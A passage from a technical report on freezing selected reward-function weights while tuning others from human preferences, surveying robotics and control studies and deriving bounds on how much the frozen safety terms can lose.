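The methods above assume that the optimiser can predict a person's choice from the features of two known trajectories. But a designer often wants to judge a reward function by the policy it produces, and usually no simple formula links the parameters to the policy's behaviour. A black-box search picks parameter values, trains a policy with them, scores or compares its behaviour, and then picks new values.

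Each added parameter multiplies the number of candidates. Trying five values of each parameter gives 25 combinations for two parameters and 5⁶ = 15,625 for six. If each candidate took the 20 hours of training that Distelzweig and colleagues' driving policy needed, testing them one after another would take about three weeks for two parameters and 36 years for six.

Practical searches try only some of the possible combinations of parameter values. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tuned between three and seven reward weights using the equivalent of 80 or 133 full training runs, depending on the training algorithm. Their search method, DEHB, trains many candidates for a ninth of the normal time, the promising ones for a third, and the best of those for the full time. It creates new candidates by combining earlier ones.

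The researchers used four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft quickly, making a four-legged robot walk far, doing the same with a human-like robot, and wiping dirt off a table with a robot arm. They did not tune the terminal rewards, which the lander receives for landing or crashing and the arm receives for finishing the table. These rewards define the task, while the tuned weights provide more frequent guidance towards it. They also left the lander's fuel cost fixed because it is a physical property of the craft. Each tuned weight could vary from zero to the next power of ten above its default, because the researchers believed that designers usually know roughly how important a term is but not the exact ratios between terms.

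Each search covered the reward weights, the training algorithm's settings (such as its learning rate), or both. PPO and SAC, in the table below, are common training algorithms.

| Task | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Training settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like robot, PPO (distance) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Human-like robot, SAC (distance) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
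| Four-legged robot, PPO (distance) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Table wiping, SAC (dirt removed, maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lander, PPO (time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Tuning the reward weights alone helped the human-like robot a great deal under SAC but did not help the four-legged robot or the lander under PPO. This is partly because the best reward weights depend on the training settings. Dierkes and colleagues measured this dependence for the lander by training it at 10,000 combinations of one training setting and one reward weight, ten times each. The best weight on distance changed strongly with the training settings, but the best weight on tilting hardly changed. A designer who freezes a reward weight at a tuned value should therefore record the training settings used to tune it.

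The search scored policies on the task itself instead of on the reward they collected. This mattered in the wiping task because the default reward function gave the arm reward for keeping contact with the table, so a policy that left some dirt and kept touching the table could collect more than one that finished quickly. Policies from the joint search cleaned better than those from tuning the training settings alone (136 against 132) but scored lower on the default reward (127 against 134). None of the scores came from human preferences. In constrained reward editing, a person's comparisons would replace the task score, and people can judge far fewer policies than a program can.

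Another way to save time is to retrain less after each edit. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang had a language model write several sub-rewards for a robot task, then kept these fixed and fitted only the weights between them to preferences. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. After the weights change, the existing policy moves towards the new optimum along the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Ordinary retraining may leave this front and pass through policies that are worse on every objective.

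Across five runs per task, the method closely matched the success rate of an expert-designed reward at unlocking a door and opening a window, and beat it at opening a cabinet. It also learned more steadily than Zeng and colleagues' method. Because Liu and colleagues changed both how the reward is fitted and how the policy is trained, these comparisons do not show how much the small number of tunable parameters contributed.

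Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, avoid retraining. Their humanoid robot has one fixed controller that takes a reward function as input, so testing a candidate reward requires a batch of simulated attempts instead of a training run. A language model writes a staged reward for a new task, such as kicking a box to a mark, and sets limits for each adjustable number. An inner search then freezes the stages and reward terms and tunes the weights and thresholds within those limits, using 192 simulated attempts per proposal. The language model can rewrite the stages in the next round, but the success criteria stay fixed throughout, so it cannot make the task easier by changing how success is measured.

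### Searches that learn from comparisons and rankings

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model that estimates how good each untested candidate is, with a measure of uncertainty. It then tests a candidate whose estimate is high or very uncertain. The preference-based version fits the model to comparisons ("the second run was better than the first") instead of scores. To freeze reward parameters, the operator gives the model only the tunable parameters, u, as input and adds the frozen values back before each test. The person comparing the runs still judges the whole behaviour, including the effects of the frozen parameters.

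Xu and colleagues use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) for the inner search, which needs only a ranking of the candidates. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the centre of the distribution towards the highest-ranked ones and stretches it in directions that have led to improvement. To do the stretching, it must estimate how much each parameter varies and how each pair varies together. This takes 21 numbers for six parameters but only three for two, so a search restricted to two parameters has much less to estimate from each ranking.

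Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, measured how the number of dimensions affects what a method can learn from rankings. They used CMA-ES to choose robot behaviours for people to rank, searching over behaviour features instead of reward weights. They then estimated a linear reward from the rankings, with one weight per feature. Candidates from CMA-ES often look alike, which makes them hard to rank, so they also built a variant, CMA-ES-IG, that clusters the candidates and shows one from the centre of each cluster. A third method chose the behaviours that would give the most information about the weights.

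In simulation, 100 artificial users each ranked four behaviours at a time for 30 rounds. The table gives the average alignment between the estimated and true weights over the rounds, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | 4 weights | 8 weights | 16 weights | 32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative behaviours | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
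| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

With the same number of rankings, every method recovered four weights far better than 32. This supports freezing parameters when feedback is scarce, as long as the frozen values are acceptable. The simulation varied only the number of weights, so it did not test the effect of freezing some at wrong values. Choosing the most informative behaviours worked best for four weights but worst for 32, where it also took about six seconds to prepare each question, compared with five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier findings that Bayesian optimisation tends to do better below ten dimensions and CMA-ES between about ten and 500. Freezing most of a large reward function's parameters may therefore change which optimiser an operator should use.

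People giving feedback care about more than accuracy. Fourteen participants taught one robot to hand over objects and another to express emotions through gestures, ranking three behaviours at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated CMA-ES-IG at 5.50 for ease of use and plain CMA-ES at 4.87. They also preferred CMA-ES-IG overall, and ranked the method that selects the most informative behaviours last. As that method's estimate improves, it keeps presenting behaviours that the estimate scores equally, so people see little sign of progress. The participants were all university students, and the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about other users.

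### Calibrating predictive controllers

Control engineers used preferences to tune chosen parameters before most of this work on robots. A model predictive controller repeatedly predicts how a system will respond to different sequences of inputs, chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and applies its first input. The cost function works like a reward function with the sign reversed.

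Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, tuned two such controllers in simulation. For a chemical reactor, they tuned the time between control decisions, the number of steps the controller looks ahead and the weight on abrupt changes of coolant temperature. They fixed the weight on missing the target concentration, so the tuned weight set the trade-off between accuracy and smooth control. For a car that keeps to its lane and overtakes a slower vehicle, they tuned five settings and again fixed the weights on the outputs.

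Their search method, GLISp, serves much the same purpose as preference-based Bayesian optimisation. After ten random experiments, it fits a smooth cost surface that agrees with the comparisons so far, then picks a new combination of settings where the surface is low or where it has tried nothing nearby. A person then compares the new result with the best so far. Tuning each controller took 50 experiments and 49 comparisons, whereas a grid with five levels per setting would have needed 125 experiments for the reactor and 3,125 for the car.

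For comparison, the researchers wrote an explicit score for the reactor. They needed several attempts to match the evaluator's preferences, and an automatic search using the resulting score produced a similar controller. For the car, they could not find a satisfactory score. Zhu, the first author, was the evaluator in both cases, so the results show that an expert can tune a few settings this way, but not how well a plant operator or a passenger would do.

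*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sequence of experiments with a fixed set of comparisons and a gradient-based fit that took a few seconds at most. The simulated system was three masses joined by springs, and the cost function had 24 adjustable numbers. A formula with known weights made the choices in place of a person. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost function predicted 92% of new choices correctly, and the controller's average cost, measured by the true formula, was 36% above that of a controller using the true weights. With 1,000 comparisons, the figures were 99.8% and 1.3%.

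The true cost function scored each position, velocity and force separately, with no terms for pairs of them. The learned cost functions typically gave such pairs substantial weights, which the data did not rule out, but the controller still performed well. A designer who knew that the pairs did not matter could have frozen 16 of the 24 parameters at zero: 15 for pairs of positions and velocities, and one for the pair of forces. This would have been easy with L-BFGS-B, one of the software's two optimisers, because it accepts a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and setting them equal freezes the parameter. Krupa and colleagues used only lower limits, to keep certain costs positive and to stop the overall scale from shrinking.

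Predictive controllers can also have hard limits outside the cost function. In the first test, the controller could not apply a force greater than 1, whatever cost function it had learned. In a second test, the researchers removed this limit and used comparisons that favoured whichever trajectory settled sooner. After 1,000 comparisons, the controller's peak force averaged 6.38. Restoring the limit would have kept the force at or below 1 without freezing any weights in the cost function.

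## Why preference updates change the wrong parameters, and how freezing prevents it

A single comparison can weaken a reward term that the person's feedback was not about, and later comparisons may never restore it. This happens because the behaviours people compare usually differ in several features. In an example from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. The delivery robot's routes A and B likewise differ in progress, smoothness and contact risk, though the staff member's remark was only about speed.

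A recorded comparison doesn't include the person's reason for their choice, and each unmasked update changes every weight in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two options. Two people who chose the same option, one because they wanted a faster delivery and the other because they thought the robot was too timid around trolleys, would therefore cause the same change, including the same cut in the contact penalty.

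That cut matters at a second junction, where the robot chooses between the quick and slow routes from the earlier examples. The quick route gains 3 units of progress, adds 5 units of contact risk and leaves smoothness unchanged. The table uses the unrounded weights from the masked and unmasked updates above.

| | Progress weight | Contact weight | Shortcut's lead | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
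| Before the comment | 1 | −1 | −2 | Refuses the shortcut |
| After the unmasked update | 1.35 | −0.74 | +0.38 | Takes the shortcut |
| After the masked update | 1.61 | −1 | −0.17 | Refuses the shortcut |

After either update, the robot does what the staff member asked at the first junction. It still avoids the shortcut only after the masked update, which leaves the contact penalty unchanged. The margin is small because the progress weight is close to the limit of 1.67 found earlier.

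If route A had carried less contact risk than route B, the unmasked update would have accidentally strengthened the penalty instead. Over many comparisons, these accidental changes roughly cancel out if faster routes are safer about as often as they are riskier, but they accumulate if faster routes tend to involve more contact, as they would in a hospital where the quickest routes run through the busiest corridors.

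### Whether more data would repair the damage

Further comparisons may not correct the contact weight, so they can't reliably replace freezing. Suppose that after the unmasked update the staff compare 100 pairs of deliveries in empty corridors. Both deliveries in each pair have the same contact risk, so the contact weight stays at −0.74 whichever delivery they prefer.

Only comparisons between options that differ in contact risk can restore the contact weight. If the staff member watches both options at the second junction and prefers the slow one, a single step at the same learning rate brings the contact weight back to −1.03. But the same step also lowers the progress weight to 1.17, and the robot goes back to route B at the first junction. Enough varied answers from a consistent person would eventually determine all the weights, so collecting more data is an alternative to freezing when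 people can judge the relevant trade-offs.

Human feedback often can't determine the weights of safety terms, because the events those terms penalise are rare. A driver who never crashes gives almost no evidence about the collision weight, as Huang and colleagues' update rule showed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds that a robot cannot safely perform arbitrary motions without a safety filter, and that with a filter people see only acceptable behaviour. It cites a 2026 position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy for the claim that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

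How much this matters depends on the term. A delivery robot may brush against trolleys every day, which would give the staff plenty of examples to compare, but a car can drive for years without a crash. Simulation also helps, which is why Merker and colleagues showed people simulated motions. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual robot that people can place in dangerous positions without damaging anything.

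A wrongly changed parameter can also produce the evidence needed to correct it. A robot with a weakened contact penalty takes more shortcuts, and the staff see the collisions and object, but their feedback comes only after the collisions have happened.

### Learning from one feature at a time

The operator knew which weight to leave tunable because the staff member gave a reason. A push on a robot arm comes without one, so the robot has to infer which feature the person meant. Losey and colleagues developed one-at-a-time learning for this situation and first published it in 2018. It chooses a new mask for each correction:

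1. The robot spreads the push along its planned path, so that the path bends towards where the person pushed but keeps the same start and end.
2. It subtracts the features of the planned path from those of the bent path.
3. It keeps the feature that changed most and sets the other differences to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining difference by a learning rate, adds the result to that feature's weight and plans a new path.

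Choosing the largest change is a simplification. In the full version, the robot calculates how the features of its best path would respond to a small change in each weight, then picks the weight whose predicted pattern best matches the push. This method accounts for how changing one weight can affect several features, but it is too slow to compute while someone is pushing the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

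Under that assumption, the choice depends on the features' units. The delivery robot's differences of (4, −3, 3) select progress, but halving the unit for contact risk would double its difference from 3 to 6 and select contact instead. Losey and colleagues avoid this by normalising the features to have the same sensitivity.

All-at-once learning updates every weight by its own feature difference, while one-at-a-time learning updates a single weight per correction. In a simulation comparing the two, a person corrected a robot that was carrying coffee too high above a table. The methods performed identically when the corrections were exact. When the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's body, the errors did not cancel out, because they tended to point the same way. The all-at-once robot therefore also learned a weight on distance to the person, which the person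 then had to undo. The person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

Twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, then corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm's reward had three features: the length of the path, the distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the table weight was wrong, and in the other the cup weight was wrong too. Every participant did both tasks with both learning methods, and the researchers told them how each method worked.

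With two wrong weights, one-at-a-time learning ended significantly closer to the correct reward function than all-at-once learning did. With one wrong weight, it left the cup angle, which had been right from the start, closer to its ideal value, but left the distance from the table further from its ideal. In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. There was no significant difference in how hard or how long people pushed.

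The task with one wrong weight is the closest to constrained reward editing, because one weight needs to change and another needs to stay fixed. One-at-a-time learning protected the correct weight but corrected the wrong one more slowly. This is probably because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the cup weight and discarded what those pushes implied about the table. An operator who already knew that only the table weight was wrong could freeze the cup weight throughout, and every push would then be used to update the table weight. The study did not test such a fixed mask.

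One-at-a-time learning alone also doesn't permanently protect a safety term. If a person's next correction changes contact risk more than any other feature, the robot will update the contact weight. An operator can combine the two approaches by multiplying the mask for each correction by a permanent mask. With a permanent mask of (1, 1, 0), the contact weight stays fixed whichever feature the robot selects.

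### Choosing the mask from what people say

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical correction with a spoken explanation such as "Stay away from the cones". A language model reads the explanation along with the feature changes that the correction caused, and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. In a second step, it proposes a change to each weight and gives its confidence in that change. The change to weight i is then

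Δwᵢ = (σᵢ²·dᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

Here dᵢ is the feature difference from the physical correction, and μᵢ is the language model's proposed change. The uncertainty σᵢ² is large when the language model's confidence is low and falls to zero at full confidence. The resistance to change, Λᵢ, comes from the mask. With the published settings, Λᵢ is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one.

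If the language model has almost no confidence in its proposals, the formula reduces to roughly dᵢ/Λᵢ. A relevant weight then moves by the full feature difference and an irrelevant one by about a millionth of it, so the irrelevant weight is effectively frozen. But at full confidence, σᵢ² is zero and the update applies the whole proposed change, even for a feature that the mask marked as irrelevant. The only remaining limit is that each proposed change is capped at five times the feature difference. A hard freeze would need another rule to set Δwᵢ to zero for irrelevant features.

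The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with a simulated person who cared most about avoiding cones and other cars. Avoiding a cone could also take the car out of its lane, through a puddle or closer to another car. The simulated person made four corrections per run, with explanations ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table gives the squared error in the learned weights after scaling, where zero is a perfect match.

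| Scene | Physical correction only | With the mask | With the mask and proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The mask alone cut the error by 31% and 49% in the two-lane scenes, but by only 7% and 10% in the more crowded ones. The full method did better everywhere, although Abi Nader and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of over 70%, holds only for the two-lane scenes. In a simulation with a robot arm, the mask barely helped, lowering the error from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method lowered it to 0.044. A mask can remove unintended changes, but it can't enlarge the intended change to the right weight, which may be much too small after only a few corrections.

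Fifteen people without specialist experience then taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. The full method learned more accurately than physical corrections alone or language alone, and participants ranked it above both. The study did not test the mask by itself, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from protecting the other weights. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the combined update avoided the wrong change that the steering alone would have caused.

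### When the choice of features is wrong

A language model can choose the wrong features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened for a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug. The state consisted of 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of the arm's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. The language model was given an instruction and marked which of these numbers mattered.

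Some instructions were clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and others were vague, such as "Stay away". A language model clarified the vague ones by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path, and its clarifications were correct 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
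| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

If a similar model chose the tunable parameters, most of its errors would be leaving parameters tunable that should be frozen. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the parameters it selected would be ones the person did not mean, and learning could change them unintentionally. With vague instructions, it would also freeze about a tenth of the parameters the person did mean. A permanent mask on the safety terms protects them from the first kind of error, but does not help when the model freezes a parameter that should be tunable.

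Hwang and colleagues also compared a hard mask with a soft one. The hard mask replaced every number marked as irrelevant with zero. The soft mask added random noise to those numbers during training and penalised the reward model whenever its output changed. With correct masks, both beat a method that used the instruction only as an extra input. With the language model's masks, the hard mask did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the soft mask still performed well. The method that used the instruction only as an input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the soft mask.

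On demonstrations with a real arm, the language model's soft masks reduced the reward lost from choosing the wrong trajectory by 44.8% compared with that method, and correct soft masks reduced it by 59.4%. The difference gives some idea of how much reward is lost because of errors in the masks.

These results support soft masks when the choice of features is unreliable, but they do not transfer directly to a frozen penalty. Hwang's masks apply to the inputs of the reward model, so an input marked as irrelevant stops affecting the reward. For the delivery robot, an instruction to go faster would make contact risk irrelevant and push its weight towards zero, whereas constrained reward editing keeps the weight at −1. The language model's judgement that the instruction was not about contact is still useful for constrained editing, provided that the operator uses it to freeze the contact weight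 rather than to remove contact from the reward.

### Feedback that isolates a feature

Another approach is to collect feedback in which only the relevant features differ, so that even an unmasked update leaves the other weights alone.

Ngui and colleagues have the person correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The path's length and the arm's posture cannot change, so only the objects that moved can explain the edit.

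They used these edits, and ordinary corrections to the robot's motion, to train neural networks that score a single feature, such as being above a laptop. In the most relevant of three simulated scenarios, a cup stood beside the laptop and only the laptop mattered. When trained on corrections to the robot's motion, all of their networks failed to distinguish the two objects and gave high scores near the original positions of both. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, a network that scored the arm's relation to each object learned roughly the right feature. Two networks that worked from the raw geometry of the scene marked too wide an area, and an earlier method did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

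The researchers trained each network five times for each number of edits, but they made all the edits themselves, so it is unclear how other people would use the technique. The method also learns only what a feature is, and not how much weight it should have. Ngui and colleagues suggest that edits which stop exactly where the robot's motion becomes acceptable could reveal the weights, but they leave this to future work. Even then, editing the scene cannot teach preferences about the robot's own speed or posture, because the motion never changes.

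Merker and colleagues choose the comparisons instead. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some features and neglect others. An existing diagnostic method sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught features and pulls the weights of the irrelevant features towards zero. It then asks about the pair of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Such pairs differ mainly in the poorly taught features.

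The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks with a robot arm, leaving one or two features poorly taught. They scored each learned reward function by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. After five questions, the method scored 13.0% higher on average than standard active learning, which starts from the unaltered estimates. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading estimates, because a version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero gained less. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for asking about the right features than for freezing the others.

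The robot can also tell the person which features to consider, and assume that the answer depends only on those. In a study with 12 participants, the altered starting estimates and these explanations each improved what the robot learned from ten questions, and combining them worked best. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study did not test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. In simulation, when the diagnosis labelled a well-taught feature as poorly taught, the robot discarded a good estimate and needed several answers to recover it. Marking a parameter as tunable by mistake is less harmful in an ordinary masked update, because the parameter starts from its current value.

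Good questions did not always protect the other weights either. In simulation, when explanations focused on a single feature, performance improved over the first few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues attribute this to a limit of 1 on the length of the weight vector, which can make the other weights shrink as one grows, much as when weights must sum to one. Freezing those weights would stop them from shrinking, but the limit would then also cap the weight the questions were meant to teach.

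When the robot controls what people compare, targeted questions can therefore prevent many of the unwanted parameter changes that a freeze would prevent. Remarks, complaints and pushes come from situations that nobody designed to isolate a feature, so updates from them still need a mask.

### When the person meant the frozen term

The staff member might have preferred route A because the robot keeps too far away from trolleys. With the contact weight frozen, the masked update instead fits the preference by raising the progress weight to 1.61. This also changes the robot's behavior where contact is not an issue. Suppose a rough shortcut through an empty corridor gains 3 units of progress and loses 4 of smoothness. The robot previously rejected the shortcut by a margin of 1 but now prefers it by 0.83, even though nobody requested a rougher delivery.

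Freezing has moved the unintended learning from the contact weight to the progress weight. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error is worse. A jolting delivery is usually easier to notice and correct than a weakened contact penalty, which may stay hidden until the robot hits someone.

It is better to leave such a comparison out of the fit. If the staff member explains that the robot is too cautious, the operator can pass the complaint to the engineers who set the penalty and leave the progress weight alone. Without an explanation, a follow-up comparison between two equally fast routes with different contact risk would help show whether the person cares about speed or contact. Some people will care about both. In Merker and colleagues' study, one participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had asked about, and another liked balancing the features themselves.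 A preference about the balance between speed and contact has no single correct mask, and an operator who freezes contact is choosing to satisfy that preference only as far as the progress weight allows.

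## What a frozen weight guarantees about behaviour

Freezing a weight fixes how many points each unit of a feature adds or subtracts, but not how much of that feature the robot's behaviour will contain. In the delivery example, raising the progress weight above 1.5 switches the robot from route B to route A, so its contact risk goes from 0 to 3 with the contact weight still at −1. Those three units subtract 3 points, as they would have before the edit. But route A's four extra units of progress now add more than 6 points, which outweighs the 3 points lost to contact and the 3 lost to reduced smoothness.

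*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) reports a more drastic change in a small simulation. A robot crosses a flat area with walls and a lawn, and chooses its path by a weighted sum of penalties for entering walls, crossing the lawn and path length. With a wall weight of 30 and a lawn weight of 3, the robot avoided the walls in all 200 test episodes. With the lawn weight raised to 10 and the wall weight unchanged, it went more than a centimetre into a wall in 189 of the 200 episodes.

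### Only the ratios between weights matter

As noted earlier, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the best route. Because of this scale invariance, raising the tunable weights can weaken a frozen one. Suppose an edit multiplies the delivery robot's progress and smoothness weights by ten and leaves the contact weight frozen:

(10, 10, −1) = 10 × (1, 1, −0.1)

The best route is the same as if the operator had only cut the contact penalty to a tenth of its original value. Route A now beats route B by 117 to 110.

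Avoiding one unit of contact risk is now worth giving up only a tenth of a unit of progress, down from a whole unit. Comparing exchange rates before and after training would reveal this change, but checking that the frozen entries are identical would not.

The equivalence holds for the best policy, but training may not find the same policy in both cases. Larger rewards can produce larger updates, and some algorithms add a bonus for varied actions, which has less effect when all the other rewards grow.

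### How much the frozen terms can lose

A freeze does support a weaker guarantee, which limits the loss in the frozen terms by the gain in the tunable ones. Write the return of a policy π as F(π) + θ·G(π). Here F is the total return from the frozen terms, θ contains the tunable weights, and G contains the totals of the features they multiply. Let π be the policy before the edit and π′ an optimal policy for the edited weights θ′. Because π′ is optimal, it scores at least as well as π under those weights:

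F(π′) + θ′·G(π′) ≥ F(π) + θ′·G(π)

Rearranging gives

F(π) − F(π′) ≤ θ′·(G(π′) − G(π))

The left side is the loss in the frozen terms, and the right side is the gain in the tunable features, valued at their new weights.

The masked update described earlier raised the progress weight to 1.61 and kept the smoothness and contact weights frozen. F is 5 for route B and 2 − 3 = −1 for route A, so switching from B to A lowers F by 6. Progress rises by 4, so the drop in F is within the limit of 4 × 1.61 = 6.44.

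If π was optimal for the old weights, the same reasoning gives a minimum loss of θ·(G(π′) − G(π)), which is 4 in this example. When only one weight is tunable and it stays positive, the two limits together imply that raising it can never improve the frozen total and lowering it can never make that total worse. An operator can therefore lower the reward for speed without reducing the frozen total, provided the robot finds the best policy each time.

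The guarantee covers the frozen terms as a group, so better smoothness could offset an increase in contact risk. To limit contact risk separately, the operator can leave only contact in F and count the change in smoothness on the other side of the inequality. The limit is then 6.44 − 3 = 3.44, and the actual increase is 3.

To calculate the limit, the operator also needs to know the new policy, or at least the largest possible change in the tunable features. If no two routes for a delivery differ by more than 4 units of progress, a progress weight of 1.61 can reduce the reward from the frozen terms by at most 6.44. If the policy falls short of the optimum by some amount, the limit rises by the same amount.

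### Tunable features that cancel a frozen penalty

Suppose the staff like having the robot within reach, so the hospital adds a tunable weight on the minutes the robot spends in a busy corridor. Suppose also that contact risk is always half the number of those minutes. At a weight of +0.5, spending eight minutes in the corridor adds 4 points, and the four units of contact risk subtract 4. The two amounts cancel for any number of minutes, so the frozen penalty, still −1 per unit of risk, no longer gives the robot a reason to leave the corridor. At a weight of +0.6, the robot gains reward by staying.

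Fitting to preferences could easily produce this result. Contact risk and corridor minutes always change together, so comparisons can show only their combined value. If the staff's choices do not depend on how long the robot spends in the corridor, the best fit makes that combined value zero. With the contact weight frozen at −1, the optimiser does this by setting the weight on minutes to +0.5.

If a frozen feature equals a weighted sum of tunable features on every available route, the tunable weights can completely cancel the frozen weight's effect. A partial correlation weakens the penalty less obviously. For example, contact risk might depend partly on time in the corridor and partly on how closely the robot passes trolleys. A positive weight on time in the corridor could then cancel the first part, so the robot would still steer around trolleys but would no longer avoid the corridor where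 they stand.

The limit derived above offers no protection here. Going from two minutes to eight lowers the frozen term by 3 points and raises the tunable term by the same amount (0.5 × 6). Capping the tunable weight works better. With a cap of +0.2, each minute in the corridor still lowers the total reward by at least 0.3 points, or 60% of the original deterrent. The operator can find such features before tuning starts by testing how well the tunable features predict the frozen one over a varied set of routes.

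### When two rewards must conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a designer can optimise one reward function without ever doing worse by another. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another increases J₁ while decreasing J₂. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward function and different returns under the other.

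In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If a person values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, a reward of 1 per room never conflicts with those values. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward does conflict with them. The person would rather have the kitchen clean than the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), but the robot gets more reward for cleaning the other two.

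Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

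The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone meets the condition. So does the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best return, so ignoring bad policies does not avoid the problem. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that one of the two reward functions must be constant, but the theorem also allows pairs that rank policies identically, such as a reward function and its double.

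A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. For an open set of policies, these frequencies fill a solid region, and each reward function ranks the points in that region along one direction. If two reward functions have different directions, a small change in the frequencies can raise the return under one and lower it under the other.

To apply this to a reward edit, we can compare the frozen part F with the whole edited reward. Unless the two rank every policy identically, or one of them is constant, some change of policy raises the total reward while reducing F. This is true for any choice of mask if the tunable terms affect the ranking at all. The same argument applies to the whole reward before and after the edit, so any edit that changes the ranking must reverse at least one pair of policies.

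With only a few policies to choose from, conflicts may not arise, as in the cleaning example with a reward of 1 per room. If the delivery robot can choose only between routes A and B, B has the higher return under both the frozen terms and the original reward. Adding a route with features (9, 5, 2) creates a conflict, because its total return is higher than B's (12 against 11) but its return from the frozen terms is lower (3 against 5).

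Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a conflict even if training would never reach the policies involved, and it ignores the size of the conflict. A small edit can reverse a choice only if the original returns were close. For example, raising the progress weight from 1 to 1.1 can reverse the ranking of two routes that differ by 4 units of progress only if their original returns differed by less than 0.4. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee of no harm, the limit on the frozen loss can still keep the harm small.

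### Two tests with trained policies

*Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* measured what happened to two safety terms, collisions and drivable area, when their weights were frozen at 1 and the other weights changed. The weights on progress, distance from other road users and comfort were set by hand to produce three driving styles. The table gives benchmark scores out of 100, where higher is better.

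| Style | Weights: progress, distance, comfort | No collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.1, 0.4, 1.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 81.1 | 97.0 |
| Balanced | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 85.3 | 96.8 |
| Speed | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 86.6 | 92.5 |

The speed style's collision score fell 1.9 points short of perfect, nearly double the balanced style's 1.0. Its drivable-area score fell 3.8 points short, more than double the balanced style's 1.8. Its progress score was only 1.3 points higher. The comfort style shows that larger tunable weights need not lower scores on the frozen terms. Its tunable weights add up to 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the balanced style, but gentle driving also tends to be safe.

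The speed style also halved the weight on keeping distance from other road users, so the results do not show how much of the damage came from the higher weight on progress. The researchers reported no error bars, so a 0.9-point difference in the collision score could be partly chance.

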